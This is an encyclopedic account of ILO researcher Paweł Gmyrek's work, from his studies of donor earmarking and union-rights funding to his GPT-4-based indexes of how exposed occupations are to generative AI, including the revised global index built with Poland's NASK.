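# Paweł Gmyrek: career and research at the International Labour Organization

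## Education, first posts at the ILO and research on aid, 2008 to 2023

Paweł Gmyrek is a political scientist and a Senior Researcher at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work. eTrade for all's *Generative AI at work*, an interview about his current research, describes him as co-author of the ILO's global index of how far generative AI (systems that produce text, images, code or other content on request) could do the tasks of each occupation. He first studied the money that rich countries give to UN agencies. Infoshare's *Pawel Gmyrek*, the technology conference's biography for his talk there in May 2026, still lists multilateral funding, aid effectiveness and human rights among the topics of his publications.

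The ILO dates from 1919 and has 187 member states. Governments, employers' organizations and workers' organizations govern it together, and it usually works through social dialogue, meaning regular consultation and negotiation among the three. It sets international labour standards, monitors whether member states keep to them, and runs development projects. A permanent staff of about 3,500, the International Labour Office, does the daily work from Geneva and field offices.

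The regular budget is funded by contributions that every member state must pay. Governments and other donors add voluntary contributions, most of which carry conditions. According to Gmyrek's *Who Cares About Workers' Rights?* (2023), voluntary contributions made up 49 per cent of the ILO's resources in the two-year budget period 2018–19. The ILO could freely decide how to spend only US$27 million of this money, because donors had earmarked the other US$772 million to some degree.

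The regular budget comes with fewer conditions than the other source, but lately it has not been more reliable. It is US$930 million for 2026–27. BusinessWorld's *ILO could face job losses if US does not pay dues* (2025), a Reuters story, described an internal plan to cut up to 295 posts in the worst case, after 225 had already been lost that year. The United States is responsible for 22 per cent of the regular budget. In April 2026 IndustriALL, a global federation of trade unions, put the arrears of all member states at more than 260 million Swiss francs, about a third of a two-year budget. By September the United States alone owed roughly US$300 million, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration’s Abandonment of the ILO Harms Workers*.

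Gmyrek has worked at the ILO since 2008 and did his academic work alongside his job. He holds a Master's degree from the Warsaw School of Economics and a PhD in political science and international relations from the University of Geneva. When Routledge published his book, *Trade Interests and UN Funding*, in 2021, he was a Senior Policy Analyst on the staff of the Deputy Director-General for Field Operations and Partnerships. No published biography lists the posts he held in the thirteen years before that.

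### Country earmarking: the thesis and the book

Gmyrek defended his doctoral thesis, *Country earmarking of the multi-bilateral aid flows in the specialised agencies*, on 1 October 2019, eleven years into his ILO career. His supervisor, Simon Hug, had published on the politics of special-purpose trust funds in 2018.

"Multi-bilateral" (multi-bi) aid is money that a government gives to a multilateral agency on condition that the agency spends it on a country, theme or project of the government's choice. It is a hybrid of state-to-state aid and an ordinary grant to an institution. Many of the UN's specialised agencies are older than development aid and at first relied on membership contributions alone. Decolonization in the 1960s led governments to create aid budgets and ministries, and agencies whose core funding had stagnated found ways to draw on that money. Across international development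 organizations, earmarked funds grew from almost nothing in 1990 to more than half of all resources by 2020.

In country earmarking, the donor names the country where the agency must spend the money. Political scientists are interested in it because the choice of countries reveals something about donors' motives, whereas the agency decides where to spend a core grant. The literature sorts the possible motives into self-interest, the recipient's need, and "merit", which covers good government and respect for human rights.

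To separate these motives, Gmyrek used a dyadic model, in which each observation is a pair of one donor and one recipient. The total aid each country receives can show whether poor countries get more, but not whether a particular donor favours its trading partners. Using data for 2000 to 2014, the period of the UN's Millennium Development Goals, he found that donor countries' commercial priorities had strongly influenced a large share of voluntary funding decisions. He concluded that the neutrality of an agency that sets and oversees international norms is open to question if its donors' trade interests decide where it works. He also concluded that plans to reform the financing of the UN's development work would meet practical limits, since donors benefit from the present arrangement.

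The book grew out of the thesis and keeps its main finding, though the publisher's summary omits the word "strongly". Routledge published the hardback in July 2021, with a copyright date of 2022, and the paperback in January 2023. One chapter, "A world to gain", describes the policy advantages a donor can pursue by linking its trade priorities to a UN agency's projects.

In *Trade Interests and UN Funding*, Gmyrek holds that it is hard to reach an "indisputably negative judgment" on commercial earmarking in the case of the specialised agencies. He argues that whether it is a curse or a blessing depends on whether the agencies also receive flexible funding, and whether those that guard international norms have the political and operational room to do so. His later paper suggests how it might be a blessing. Donors may fund ILO projects in countries that matter to them commercially because they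 want labour standards to take hold there, in which case their self-interest aligns with the agency's mandate.

That defence depends on conditions, and the one about flexible money has become harder to meet since he wrote because of arrears in the regular budget. Statistical work on the World Bank and other development lenders has also linked earmarked funding to poorer project performance and lower cost-effectiveness, a problem unrelated to trade motives.

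### Do donors respond to violations of union rights?

The 2023 paper covers only the ILO and examines merit rather than self-interest. Two of the ILO's fundamental conventions protect the freedom to form unions and to bargain collectively, and all member states must respect those rights simply because they are members. A supervisory system, including the Committee on Freedom of Association, examines complaints and publishes its findings. Gmyrek asked whether donors consider those findings when they choose where the ILO should spend their money.

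Donors have a practical reason to care about union rights, because social dialogue requires free and independent unions. Gmyrek remarks that one can hardly imagine a meaningful consultation on wages in a country where union leaders are in prison. It is less obvious how a conscientious donor should respond to violations. Cutting aid would punish the government, but governments can now find finance elsewhere, the cut may weaken local watchdogs, and countries that expect to lose aid over a bad report have less reason to ratify conventions. A donor could instead send its funds directly to workers' organizations, or fund a neutral topic and hope for an opening later. Gmyrek derived two testable patterns from these options: more violations bring more money, as a remedy, or less money, as a sanction. He gave the name "no one cares" to the null hypothesis that violations and funding are unrelated.

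The supervisory bodies write their findings as legal prose, which cannot be used directly in a regression. Two other researchers, David Kucera and Dora Sari, had already developed the Labour Rights Indicators, which convert the findings and some additional legal sources into a score for each country. In the version Gmyrek used, scores run from 1 to 10, with 10 for the worst violations. He matched the scores for 2009, 2012, 2015, 2016 and 2017 with aid in the following year, assuming that donors need about a year to react. He took the aid figures from the ILO's public dashboard of development projects and removed by hand every allocation not tied to a country. The full dataset contains 14,210 observations, covering 22 donors, 137 recipient countries and five observation years. The main estimates use 9,890 of these observations.

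The model borrows its form from the gravity equation of trade economics, in which the trade between two countries depends on their sizes and the distance between them. Gmyrek put earmarked aid in the place of trade. After taking logarithms, the equation is:

ln CAID = α + β₁ ln X + β₂ ln Y + β₃ ln Z + e

CAID is the country-earmarked contribution from one donor to one recipient in one year. X stands for features of the donor, such as its income per head, and Y for features of the recipient, including its labour rights score. Z stands for features of the pair, such as trade and distance, and e is the error term. He expressed each contribution as a share of the donor's total earmarked aid to the ILO between 2009 and 2017, so that large and small donors could be compared.

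Most donors give nothing to most countries, so 9,243 of the 9,890 observations are zeros. An ordinary regression handles such data badly. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and dropping the zeros would discard every decision not to fund a country, which is half of the study's subject. Gmyrek used a Tobit model, which treats a zero as a cut-off reading. It assumes that each donor has some underlying inclination to fund each country and gives money only once that inclination passes a threshold. The model also assumes, as he acknowledges, that whatever makes a donor more likely to give also makes it give more, and in the same proportion.

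These are the average effects Gmyrek estimated across funded and unfunded pairs:

| Factor | Effect | Standard error | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of union rights | 0.0176 | 0.0145 | No |
| Civil liberties score | −0.0163 | 0.0234 | No |
| Corruption index | 0.0301 | 0.0215 | No |
| Distance in UN voting | 0.0167 | 0.0115 | No |
| Aid from the same donor the year before | 4.308 | 0.526 | Yes |
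| ILO spending in the country | 0.0135 | 0.00175 | Yes |
| Recipient's income per head | −0.0397 | 0.0120 | Yes |
| Importance as export market for the donor | 0.0134 | 0.00534 | Yes |
| Importance as import market for the donor | 0.00841 | 0.00349 | Yes |
| Distance from the donor's capital | −0.0371 | 0.0128 | Yes |

Violations of union rights did not systematically raise or lower funding. Gmyrek tried to overturn this result by replacing the overall violations score with its separate scores for law and practice, removing civil liberties from the model, adding variables one at a time, and using an automated procedure to search for any combination of variables in which the score mattered. He wrote in the appendix that, "no matter how hard I try," he could find no statistical justification for a link.

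Donors' choices mostly reflected habit and convenience. Contributions were on average more than four times as large in countries that the same donor had funded the year before. Donors also favoured countries where the ILO already had large operations, poorer countries, and countries nearer home, which is evidence against the idea that they use the agency to reach places they cannot easily reach themselves. Trade mattered, as it had in the thesis. A country's importance as a market for the donor's exports had a larger effect than its importance as a source of imports. Gmyrek describes the effect as nearly twice as large, but his estimates give a ratio of about 1.6. The margins of error on the two estimates overlap, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

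Still, "no one cares" is too strong a conclusion for the test alone to support. The estimates pool all 22 donors, so if some punish violations while others send money to remedy them, the two reactions would cancel out and look like indifference. The scores also change little from year to year, so donors had few changes to react to. Gmyrek also left out the countries, including Afghanistan and Chad, that Kucera and Sari had flagged because violations there were known to be worse than their sources showed. Those may be the countries where rights most influence officials' decisions about aid.

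Fifteen countries, including Belarus, China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Viet Nam, had the worst possible score in every year observed. Between 2012 and 2021 they received US$179 million in earmarked aid through the ILO. Gmyrek sorted the projects by theme and marked each theme as directly related to core union rights or not. About 41 per cent of the money, some US$73 million, went to themes directly related to those rights. He concluded that donors had not ignored them completely.

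The 41 per cent figure depends a good deal on how the projects are sorted. It includes US$38 million under "fundamental principles" and "labour standards", headings broad enough to cover work on other rights. Without them, the share drops to about 20 per cent. The theme named for workers' organizations received less than US$150,000 in ten years. The figure could also be too low, since a project on employment or skills may have a union component that its title does not mention. Gmyrek gives the ILO's programme in Qatar as an example. He gives no matching share for countries with better scores, so the figure cannot show that donors adjust their themes to the violations.

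### What Gmyrek recommended

Gmyrek worried that if earmarked money had no connection with the supervisory system, the ILO could gradually drift towards general development projects shaped by donors' preferences, and its role as keeper of standards could lose its substance. He did not ask for a fixed scale of rewards and sanctions, however. When a government has jailed unionists, he argued, the solution is mainly political. He gave the example of Solidarity's leaders in Poland in the early 1980s, whom extra donor funding for ILO union projects could have helped only to a limited extent.

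Gmyrek first proposed that ILO staff put the supervisory findings into a form that aid officials without legal training could use. At the time, the most accessible tool of this kind was on a university website in the United States. He also suggested that projects in the worst-scoring countries might have to include a component on union rights, and that the ILO should press other UN agencies to take the same information into account.

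The third proposal, which he thought perhaps the most important, concerns the donors. In many governments the labour ministry follows the ILO's standards while a foreign or development ministry holds the aid budget, and the two would have to work together before an ILO finding could affect a grant. Donors also tend to fix a list of priority countries first, so any check on rights comes too late for countries left off the list. He proposed separate funds for union rights that donors could attach to broader programmes. The proposals do not specify how much weight a donor should give a bad score, and his results provide no basis for deciding this.

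By the time the paper appeared, Gmyrek had moved to the ILO's Research Department, and he thanked his colleague Janine Berg for her patience with its weaker drafts. The work had given him practice in assembling data from an agency's own accounts and fitting one model to more than a hundred countries. It had also made him think about the effects of turning text into numbers. He coded the project themes himself but relied on Kucera and Sari's scores for the legal findings, and he asked whether a faulty score could explain his null result. He did not think so, because trained labour lawyers had done the scoring, experts had validated it, and the unreliable cases were flagged.

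## The move to the Research Department and the first studies with GPT-4, 2022 to 2024

Gmyrek moved to the Research Department sometime between mid-2021 and 2023. No published biography gives the exact date or the reason. By January 2024 he was a Senior Researcher, a title he still holds.

By the spring of 2023, Gmyrek was writing about AI with Janine Berg, a senior economist in the department who was known for her work on digital labour platforms and job quality and had reviewed his drafts on union rights. Their policy brief for a UN forum on science and technology, *Automation Hits the Knowledge Worker* (Berg and Gmyrek, 2023), is dated 21 April, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Before they had any estimates of their own, they argued that public attention was on job losses, while the larger effect would probably be a change in what knowledge workers do from day to day.

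The estimates came four months later, in August 2023, in the working paper *Generative AI and jobs* (Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond, 2023). The third author, David Bescond, was from the ILO's statistics department, which holds the labour force surveys that a global estimate requires. A peer-reviewed version appeared on 30 September 2025 in a special issue of the Polish Journal of Economics, published by the Warsaw School of Economics, after a revised index with new scores had already come out.

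### How the 2023 study scored occupations

Economists who study automation usually start from either job advertisements or lists of what each occupation involves. Advertisements show which skills employers want, but in many poorer countries most vacancies never appear online. In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) therefore started from occupations, which they could match to official employment statistics.

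Gmyrek and his co-authors wanted to measure exposure, meaning the degree to which generative AI could do the tasks of an occupation. Exposure is a technical potential, and an exposed job may last for decades if employers do not fully deploy the technology. They had in mind the precedent of Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's well-known study of computerization, which many people cited as a forecast of mass unemployment although Frey and Osborne had distinguished potential from predicted effects.

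The tasks came from ISCO-08, the international classification of occupations. Its official documentation lists 3,123 tasks for the 436 occupations at the most detailed level, with between 4 and 14 tasks for most occupations. A computer program sent the tasks one at a time, with the code of the occupation, to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. The instructions were to score the potential to automate each task with GPT technology between 0 and 1, and to justify the score briefly. For a primary school teacher, GPT-4 gave 0.60 to preparing lesson plans, 0.30 to instructing children and 0.15 to keeping discipline. Including tests, the exercise took about 25,000 requests. OpenAI supplied US$1,000 of free credit, of which the study used about US$600. The three authors declared no affiliation with the company.

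They asked GPT-4 for each score twice, once for a job in a high-income country and once for a job in a low-income one. The two sets of scores differed so little that they kept only the high-income set. They also had GPT-4 write its own list of ten tasks for every occupation. Those tasks were vaguer than the official ones and tended to get higher scores, so the wording of a task affects how automatable it looks. The main results use the official tasks, except for the armed forces, for which ISCO-08 lists none.

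To check whether the scores were stable, Gmyrek and colleagues had GPT-4 score five randomly chosen tasks 100 times each. Cutting and washing hair averaged 0.06 and keeping library records 0.73, and no standard deviation exceeded 0.05. This showed good consistency, but consistent scores can still be wrong. To judge accuracy, they relied on their own reading of the scores and on earlier work by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had found GPT-4's ratings close to those of human experts. The revised index later included its own human ratings.

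An occupation's score is the simple average of its task scores. Every task has equal weight because labour force surveys do not record how long people spend on each one.

An average alone cannot distinguish a job made up of moderately exposed tasks from a job in which some tasks are highly exposed and others hardly at all. The study therefore also used the standard deviation of the task scores, which measures how widely they are spread. Writing μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation, an occupation has:

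- automation potential if μ > 0.6 and μ − σ > 0.5
- augmentation potential if μ < 0.4 and μ + σ > 0.5

A job has automation potential if most of its tasks are exposed, so the technology could do much of it. A job has augmentation potential if some tasks are exposed but others still need a person, and the technology is more likely to help the worker than replace them.

The example below applies the rule to two occupations with five tasks each. The occupations, tasks and scores are made up, and only the thresholds come from the study.

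| Invented records clerk | Score | Invented home-care nurse | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entering data from forms | 0.80 | Writing up visit notes | 0.70 |
| Drafting routine letters | 0.75 | Planning the week's visits | 0.60 |
| Checking records for gaps | 0.70 | Comforting the patient | 0.20 |
| Answering standard enquiries | 0.65 | Giving injections | 0.15 |
| Sorting incoming documents | 0.60 | Changing dressings | 0.10 |

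The clerk has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The mean is above 0.6, and the mean minus the standard deviation (0.62) is above 0.5, so the clerk has automation potential. The nurse has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.28. The mean is below 0.4, and the mean plus the standard deviation (0.63) is above 0.5, so the nurse has augmentation potential.

If better software raised the scores for the nurse's two office tasks to 0.90 and 0.80, the mean would rise to 0.43 and the nurse would drop out of the augmentation group, even though the technology had become more useful to her and no better at changing dressings. The label "augmentation" therefore depends on what the technology can do at the time. It is also an inference, because the program's prompts covered only how far GPT-4 could automate each task, not whether a worker would do the job better with its help.

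### From occupations to employment

The last step was to count the people in each group of occupations. Only 59 countries, including eight low-income and eight high-income ones, had survey data at the most detailed level of ISCO-08. For the others, Gmyrek and colleagues used progressively broader categories. If a country reported only how many people worked in a broad category, they assumed that the share of automatable jobs within it matched the average for countries at the same income level with better data. This brought the total to 141 countries, and they estimated the remaining 48 by the same approach to match the ILO's employment figures for 189 countries in 2021. The totals are therefore much less certain than their decimal places imply, and Gmyrek and colleagues advised reading them as a general trend.

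Clerical support was the only broad group of occupations with high exposure. About 24 per cent of its tasks scored above 0.75, the study's threshold for high exposure, and another 58 per cent scored between 0.5 and 0.75. In the other groups, high-scoring tasks made up at most 4 per cent and medium-scoring tasks at most 25 per cent. This gap is large enough that it would remain even if the individual scores contained considerable error.

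Jobs with automation potential accounted for 5.5 per cent of employment in high-income countries and 0.4 per cent in low-income countries. The study applied the same task scores everywhere, so this gap comes entirely from the mix of occupations, as a larger share of workers in rich countries are clerks. The shares of jobs with augmentation potential were much closer, at 13.4 and 10.4 per cent respectively.

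The mix of occupations also explains the difference between the sexes. Worldwide, 3.7 per cent of women's jobs, about 48 million, had automation potential, compared with 1.4 per cent of men's. In high-income countries the figures were 7.8 and 2.9 per cent. Women also had a slightly larger share of jobs with augmentation potential, 13.9 per cent compared with 12.4 per cent for men.

For poorer countries, Gmyrek and colleagues worried more about jobs that might never exist than about losing existing ones. As countries grow richer, employment normally moves from elementary work into offices, and clerical jobs have been an important way into paid employment for women. If software takes over clerical work first, those jobs may never be created, and the low figure of 0.4 per cent does not include them. Some middle-income countries already have many such jobs to lose. Call centres in the Philippines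 employed half a million people in 2016, and 53 per cent of them were women.

Many occupations fitted neither definition. The study called those between the two groups "the big unknown" because they typically have high average scores but also a wide spread, so their future depends on how the technology develops. The text of the 2025 version says they make up 16.2 per cent of world employment, or 553 million workers, but the accompanying chart gives 9.1 per cent, or 299 million. The chart's breakdown by income group fits the lower number. Even at that number, the group is about four times the size of the one with automation potential, which is about 2.3 per cent of world employment. Most of the publicity centred on the comparison of automation with augmentation, which leaves these workers out.

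Gmyrek and his co-authors regarded their estimates as an upper bound on exposure. They argued that GPT-4 had probably learned from an optimistic literature on automation, and that it had scored tasks as if every workplace had the electricity, internet connections and money of a rich country. They gave the example of garment factories, where earlier studies had predicted automation but people still do the stitching because fabric is hard for machines to handle. The bound holds only for the technology of 2023. The researchers did not forecast AI progress, but they expected both groups of jobs to grow as the systems improved.

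They also wrote that policymakers should not take the study as "a calming voice". Some did present it that way. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs titled its summary *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, but the text mentioned changes to work intensity and autonomy without saying that they would be for the better. The exposure scores cannot show whether jobs will improve, because a clerk who no longer has to write routine letters may get more interesting work or just more letters to handle.

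### Comparing GPT-4 with people in the United Kingdom

A second study, which used about US$400 of OpenAI credit, compared GPT-4's judgements of the standing of occupations with those of a large sample of people. The results show what kind of errors GPT-4 makes when it turns a job title into a number, but they do not directly test whether it can judge automation.

Gmyrek's co-authors were Christoph Lutz, a professor at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo, and Gemma Newlands, who teaches and researches AI and work at the Oxford Internet Institute. The human ratings came from a survey that Lutz and Newlands had run in March 2022 with funding from a Norwegian research project. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024) lists the three names alphabetically to show that they contributed equally. The ILO issued it as a working paper in January 2024, and the British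 Journal of Industrial Relations published a later version (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2025).

A commercial provider selected the survey's 2,429 respondents to match the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. Half of them rated prestige and the other half rated social value, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 580 titles included 576 occupations, covering the whole of ISCO-08, and four other roles, such as student and retiree. Each person rated about 245 titles. In June 2023 the researchers had GPT-4 rate the same titles fifty times, instructing it to answer as an average UK resident would.

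GPT-4's scores were higher on average than those in the survey, at 54.1 against 45.9 for prestige and 63.5 against 48.9 for social value. The researchers then standardized both sets, so that each score showed only how far an occupation stood above or below the average of its own set. The two standardized rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value (1 would be a perfect match).

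The correlation was weakest for clerical workers, the group at the centre of the exposure study, at 0.68 for prestige and 0.72 for social value. This may simply be because people see most clerical jobs as roughly equal in standing, so small disagreements are enough to reorder them and lower the correlation.

Despite the high overall correlation, GPT-4's scores for some jobs were far from the survey's. Gmyrek and colleagues found that the two differed by more than half a standard deviation on 110 job titles for prestige and 132 for social value, about a fifth of the list in each case. GPT-4 overrated new digital occupations in particular. It gave "chatbot conversation trainer" 54 points for prestige, compared with 33 in the survey. It also overrated the social value of charity collectors, giving them 78 points, compared with 45 in the survey.

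By contrast, GPT-4 underrated lifeguards relative to other occupations. Its raw score for their social value was almost the same as the survey's, 70 against 69. But the survey's average was much lower, so respondents had placed lifeguards some 20 points above the typical occupation, while GPT-4 had placed them only about 6 points above. From GPT-4's written justifications, the researchers concluded that it might give too much weight to formal qualifications and too little to a job's social role. GPT-4 also underrated firefighters, village healers and several illegal trades. It gave nearly all the illegal trades a prestige score of zero, while survey respondents gave even pimps nearly 8 points.

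To find out whose opinions GPT-4 had reproduced, the researchers then divided the respondents into twelve groups by age, sex and ethnicity and compared each group's prestige ratings with GPT-4's for a core list of 130 occupations. GPT-4's ratings were closest to those of white men and women over 25, and furthest from those of non-white men of all ages and non-white women of 55 or older.

Non-white men of 55 or older differed most from white women of the same age. They rated professional and managerial jobs lower, and machine operators, service workers and others higher. Although all of them were UK nationals, 80 per cent had come from other countries, and Gmyrek and colleagues suggested that they might value the kinds of jobs that newcomers can get. Only 23 per cent of the whole sample was non-white, so the group must have been fairly small, and some of the poor fit between its ratings and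 GPT-4's may come from the greater noise in small-group averages. The researchers also told GPT-4 to answer as a member of this group, but this raised the share of variation explained by a negligible 0.01. GPT-4 mentioned the group's characteristics in its justifications but gave no credible reason why its members might see jobs differently.

They concluded that GPT-4 could help researchers to pilot a survey or estimate average opinion, but could not replace surveys of minorities. It also reproduced little of the disagreement among people, tending to repeat a few values where their ratings of an occupation ranged widely. The paper's title refers to a further risk that people who ask a chatbot for career advice, or employers who build one into recruitment, may absorb its ranking of occupations and help to make it true. This was a hypothesis, and the study did not measure any such effect.

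### Digital access in Latin America

In the exposure study, Gmyrek and his co-authors had treated every country as if it were rich, though they knew this was far from true. In 2022 some 2.7 billion people had no internet access, and in a World Bank survey 49 per cent of firms in developing countries reported power cuts. His next paper measured one of these obstacles.

*Buffer or Bottleneck?* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024) is a joint study of Latin America by the ILO and the World Bank, where Hernan Winkler is an economist. The two institutions published it in July 2024. The title refers to two possible effects of poor digital access. Poor access may protect some jobs, at least for a time, because a firm without computers cannot replace its clerks with a chatbot. It may also prevent a teacher or a manager from using a tool that would make the work faster.

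The study combined exposure scores with household and labour force surveys that the researchers had made comparable across countries. They then adjusted exposure for the likelihood that workers had access to digital technology. The 2023 estimates had counted workers in exposed occupations in the same way whether or not they used a computer.

The ILO's *Generative AI could transform millions of jobs in Latin America* reported that between 26 and 38 per cent of jobs in the region were exposed to generative AI. This range is far higher than the 2023 automation figures because it covers all exposed jobs, including those that the technology might improve. But nearly half of the jobs that could gain from augmentation, up to 17 million by the ILO's estimate, were held back because the workers did not use digital technology. The problem was worse in the region's poorer countries.

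Low-income countries had almost as large a share of jobs that AI could assist as rich countries did, but a large part of this augmentation potential is out of reach without equipment and connections. Even a worker with a computer may lack the training to use AI well, or an employer willing to pay for it.

A later background paper for the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* extended the question to 135 countries. The ILO reported the paper's finding that, because of digital gaps and differences in how people work, developing economies may experience the disruption before the productivity gains.

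## The Polish project and the revised global index, 2024 to 2026

The 2023 scores depended almost entirely on GPT-4. A project in Poland gave Gmyrek the chance to add human raters. He worked with NASK, the national research institute for digital technology. The Ministry of Digital Affairs, which oversees NASK, funded the project with a special-purpose grant.

*Raport Otwarcia* ("Opening Report"; Gmyrek, Kamiński and colleagues, 2024) set out a plan to build a new exposure index, then interview workers and managers, and then run a national survey. Most forecasts at the time covered the United States or the whole world, so Polish officials had to assume that their labour market would behave the same way. The team also thought Poland was a useful model for other countries because it was a high-income country that had recently been an emerging economy. Its unemployment rate had fallen from about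 20 per cent when it joined the European Union in 2004 to about 3 per cent. The government's 2020 AI strategy had included plans for an observatory to track the technology's effects on work, but nobody had set one up.

In the opening report, the team was sceptical of talk about an "end of work". In a footnote, they called an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu more realistic. He estimated that generative AI, in its form at the time, would raise total productivity by about 0.7 per cent over ten years.

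Eight people wrote the 2025 publications. Gmyrek and Berg worked in the ILO's Research Department, and Balint Nafradi worked in statistics at the ILO. The other five, from NASK's analysis and research department, were Marek Troszyński (who also teaches at Civitas University in Warsaw), Karol Kamiński, Agnieszka Ładna, Konrad Rosłaniec and the department's director, Filip Konopczyński. Konopczyński was the only one of the eight not named on the opening report. The ILO contributed the 2023 method and its collection of labour force surveys, while NASK's department specializes in social research on technology. David Bescond again calculated the global employment figures, but this time he was not an author.

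The global index was launched on 20 May 2025, according to the ILO news release *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI*. Gmyrek and colleagues presented it in a working paper subtitled *A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*. NASK's *Dodatek Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja* (2025), a supplement to the Polish report, describes the index as one of the results of the Polish project. In June, Troszyński, Berg and colleagues (2025) applied the index to Poland in *Generatywna sztuczna inteligencja a polski rynek pracy* ("Generative AI and the Polish labour market"), which also reported on the interviews and the national survey.

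### From workers' ratings to a global index

The Polish labour ministry keeps a list of 2,541 occupations, each of which falls within an ISCO-08 occupation. The list has 29,753 tasks, nearly ten times as many as ISCO-08. One of its 71 clerical occupations is invoice clerk, which has seven tasks. One of these tasks, issuing sales invoices, illustrates how the procedure worked.

Three language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini Flash 1.5) first scored every task between 0 and 1, as GPT-4 had done in 2023. All three rated clerical work as the most exposed. Their scores for other work differed, and Gmyrek and colleagues found it hard to judge which model to follow. Gemini, for example, placed most tasks either below 0.25 or above 0.6. The team did not analyse these scores further and turned to human judgement instead.

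Almost 30,000 tasks were too many for a survey, so the team drew a sample of 2,861, representative of each of the nine broad groups of occupations. It included 256 of the 768 clerical tasks, which gave the invoice task a one-in-three chance of selection. The team recruited 1,640 employed people through an online panel, and each rated 35 tasks from their own broad group. They first read a short text explaining that generative AI could write, translate, program and make images. A clerical worker who drew the invoice task would have seen it beside the name of the occupation and rated it on a slider from 0 (no potential for automation) to 100 (full potential). The team then removed 105 people who had answered "don't know" to most questions, and discarded all other "don't know" answers. That left 52,558 ratings, or about 18 per task.

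Some of the averages were implausible. Workers' ratings averaged 0.43 for welding and 0.55 for installing robots at new workstations, although generative AI can do neither. The second group of raters, mainly from the ILO, NASK and Polish ministries, therefore reviewed 608 of the tasks. The team chose these experts for their knowledge of labour markets, reasoning that technologists tend to overrate what technology can do in a workplace.

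The team had already grouped the sampled tasks into clusters by similarity of meaning and survey score so that it could apply the experts' corrections more widely. The experts reviewed one to five tasks from each cluster. They saw the workers' average and could keep it or enter their own score.

GPT-4o and Gemini then arbitrated between the two groups, and the average of the two models' scores became the final score. The prompt described the workers as having practical knowledge of the work and the experts as having more theoretical knowledge, so that the models would not automatically favor the experts' scores. For keeping records of children's classes, the workers' average was 0.16, the experts' was 0.43 and the final score was 0.30. For welding, the final score was the experts' 0.05. The models also estimated corrected scores for the 2,253 tasks that the experts had not reviewed, based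 on the corrected scores of similar tasks.

The last stage extended these judgements to tasks that nobody had rated. For each new task, the program gave GPT-4o examples consisting of the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tasks from the survey, and the 30 closest in meaning to the new one. It scored the 3,265 tasks of ISCO-08 (the count includes tasks that several occupations share). The new score differed from the 2023 score by more than a quarter on 364 of them. The authors voted on these, then settled the 64 remaining disagreements in a group discussion.

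The model finally scored all the Polish tasks, including those in the survey, using the agreed scores as further examples. It gave issuing sales invoices a score of 0.75. The average for the invoice clerk's seven tasks is 0.69, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

### Four levels of exposure

The revised index replaces the 2023 categories of automation, augmentation and "the big unknown" with four levels, called gradients, and two lower categories. It still uses the mean (μ) and standard deviation (σ) of an occupation's task scores.

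| Category | Rule | Example (μ, σ) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | μ ≥ 0.6 and μ − σ ≥ 0.5 | Data entry clerks (0.70, 0.03) |
| Gradient 3 | 0.5 ≤ μ < 0.6 | Translators (0.59, 0.11) |
| Gradient 2 | 0.4 ≤ μ < 0.5 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Graphic designers (0.49, 0.09) |
| Gradient 1 | μ < 0.4 and μ + σ ≥ 0.5 | Shop sales assistants (0.38, 0.16) |
| Minimal exposure | μ < 0.5 and μ + σ > 0.4, outside Gradients 1 and 2 | Lawyers (0.36, 0.09) |
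| Not exposed | All others | Primary school teachers (0.26, 0.09) |

Gradients 4 and 1 have almost the same thresholds as the old automation and augmentation groups, respectively, and Gradients 2 and 3 cover the range between them. An occupation whose scores rise now moves to a higher gradient instead of dropping out of the augmentation group.

The lower boundary classifies some jobs oddly. Car, taxi and van drivers have a mean of only 0.28 but count as exposed because their task scores vary widely (0.23). Telecommunications engineering technicians have a mean of 0.45 but fall into the minimal category because their task scores hardly vary (0.04). The rule selects jobs in which at least some tasks are clearly exposed, which is reasonable if the aim is to find work that may change. But it also means that the headline total includes millions of drivers and shop assistants whose work is mostly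 things generative AI cannot do.

### One job in four

About 24 per cent of workers worldwide are in one of the four gradients. The share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Gradient 4 accounts for 3.3 per cent of jobs worldwide, including 4.7 per cent of women's jobs and 2.4 per cent of men's. In high-income countries, it accounts for 9.6 per cent of women's jobs and 3.5 per cent of men's. Gmyrek and colleagues again treated the estimates as an upper limit, this time for the technology of early 2025.

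They described the overall share as lower than in 2023, using the higher of the two published figures for the old "big unknown", 16.2 per cent. With the lower figure, 9.1 per cent, the three old categories add up to about 24 per cent, and the overall share has hardly changed.

Thirteen occupations, most of them clerical, are in Gradient 4, even though clerical scores fell. In 2023 GPT-4 had assigned scores of up to 0.9 to tasks such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, but two years of experience with the tools had shown how much human effort these tasks still required. Scores rose for several professional and technical jobs. Financial analysts and web and multimedia developers are now in Gradient 4, while translators, applications programmers and investment advisers are in Gradient 3. The team attributed the rise to models that could handle images, audio and video and were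 beginning to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Scores for software jobs have probably become outdated fastest, since the ability to carry out multi-step tasks was still new when the team did its work.

These changes do not form a time series. The clerical scores fell because people reconsidered them, even though the technology had improved, and part of the rise elsewhere may also come from the new method. The gradients could show how occupations move over time only if later editions rated tasks the same way.

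### Poland at the end of 2024

In Poland 30.3 per cent of jobs, about 5.1 million, are exposed to generative AI to some degree, and 4.9 per cent are in Gradient 4, the top exposure group. Among clerical workers, 47.2 per cent are in Gradient 4. Some 39.1 per cent of women's jobs are exposed, compared with 22.8 per cent of men's. In Polskie Radio's *Up to 5 million Polish jobs at risk from generative AI* (2025), Gmyrek explained that women "dominate office and administrative roles".

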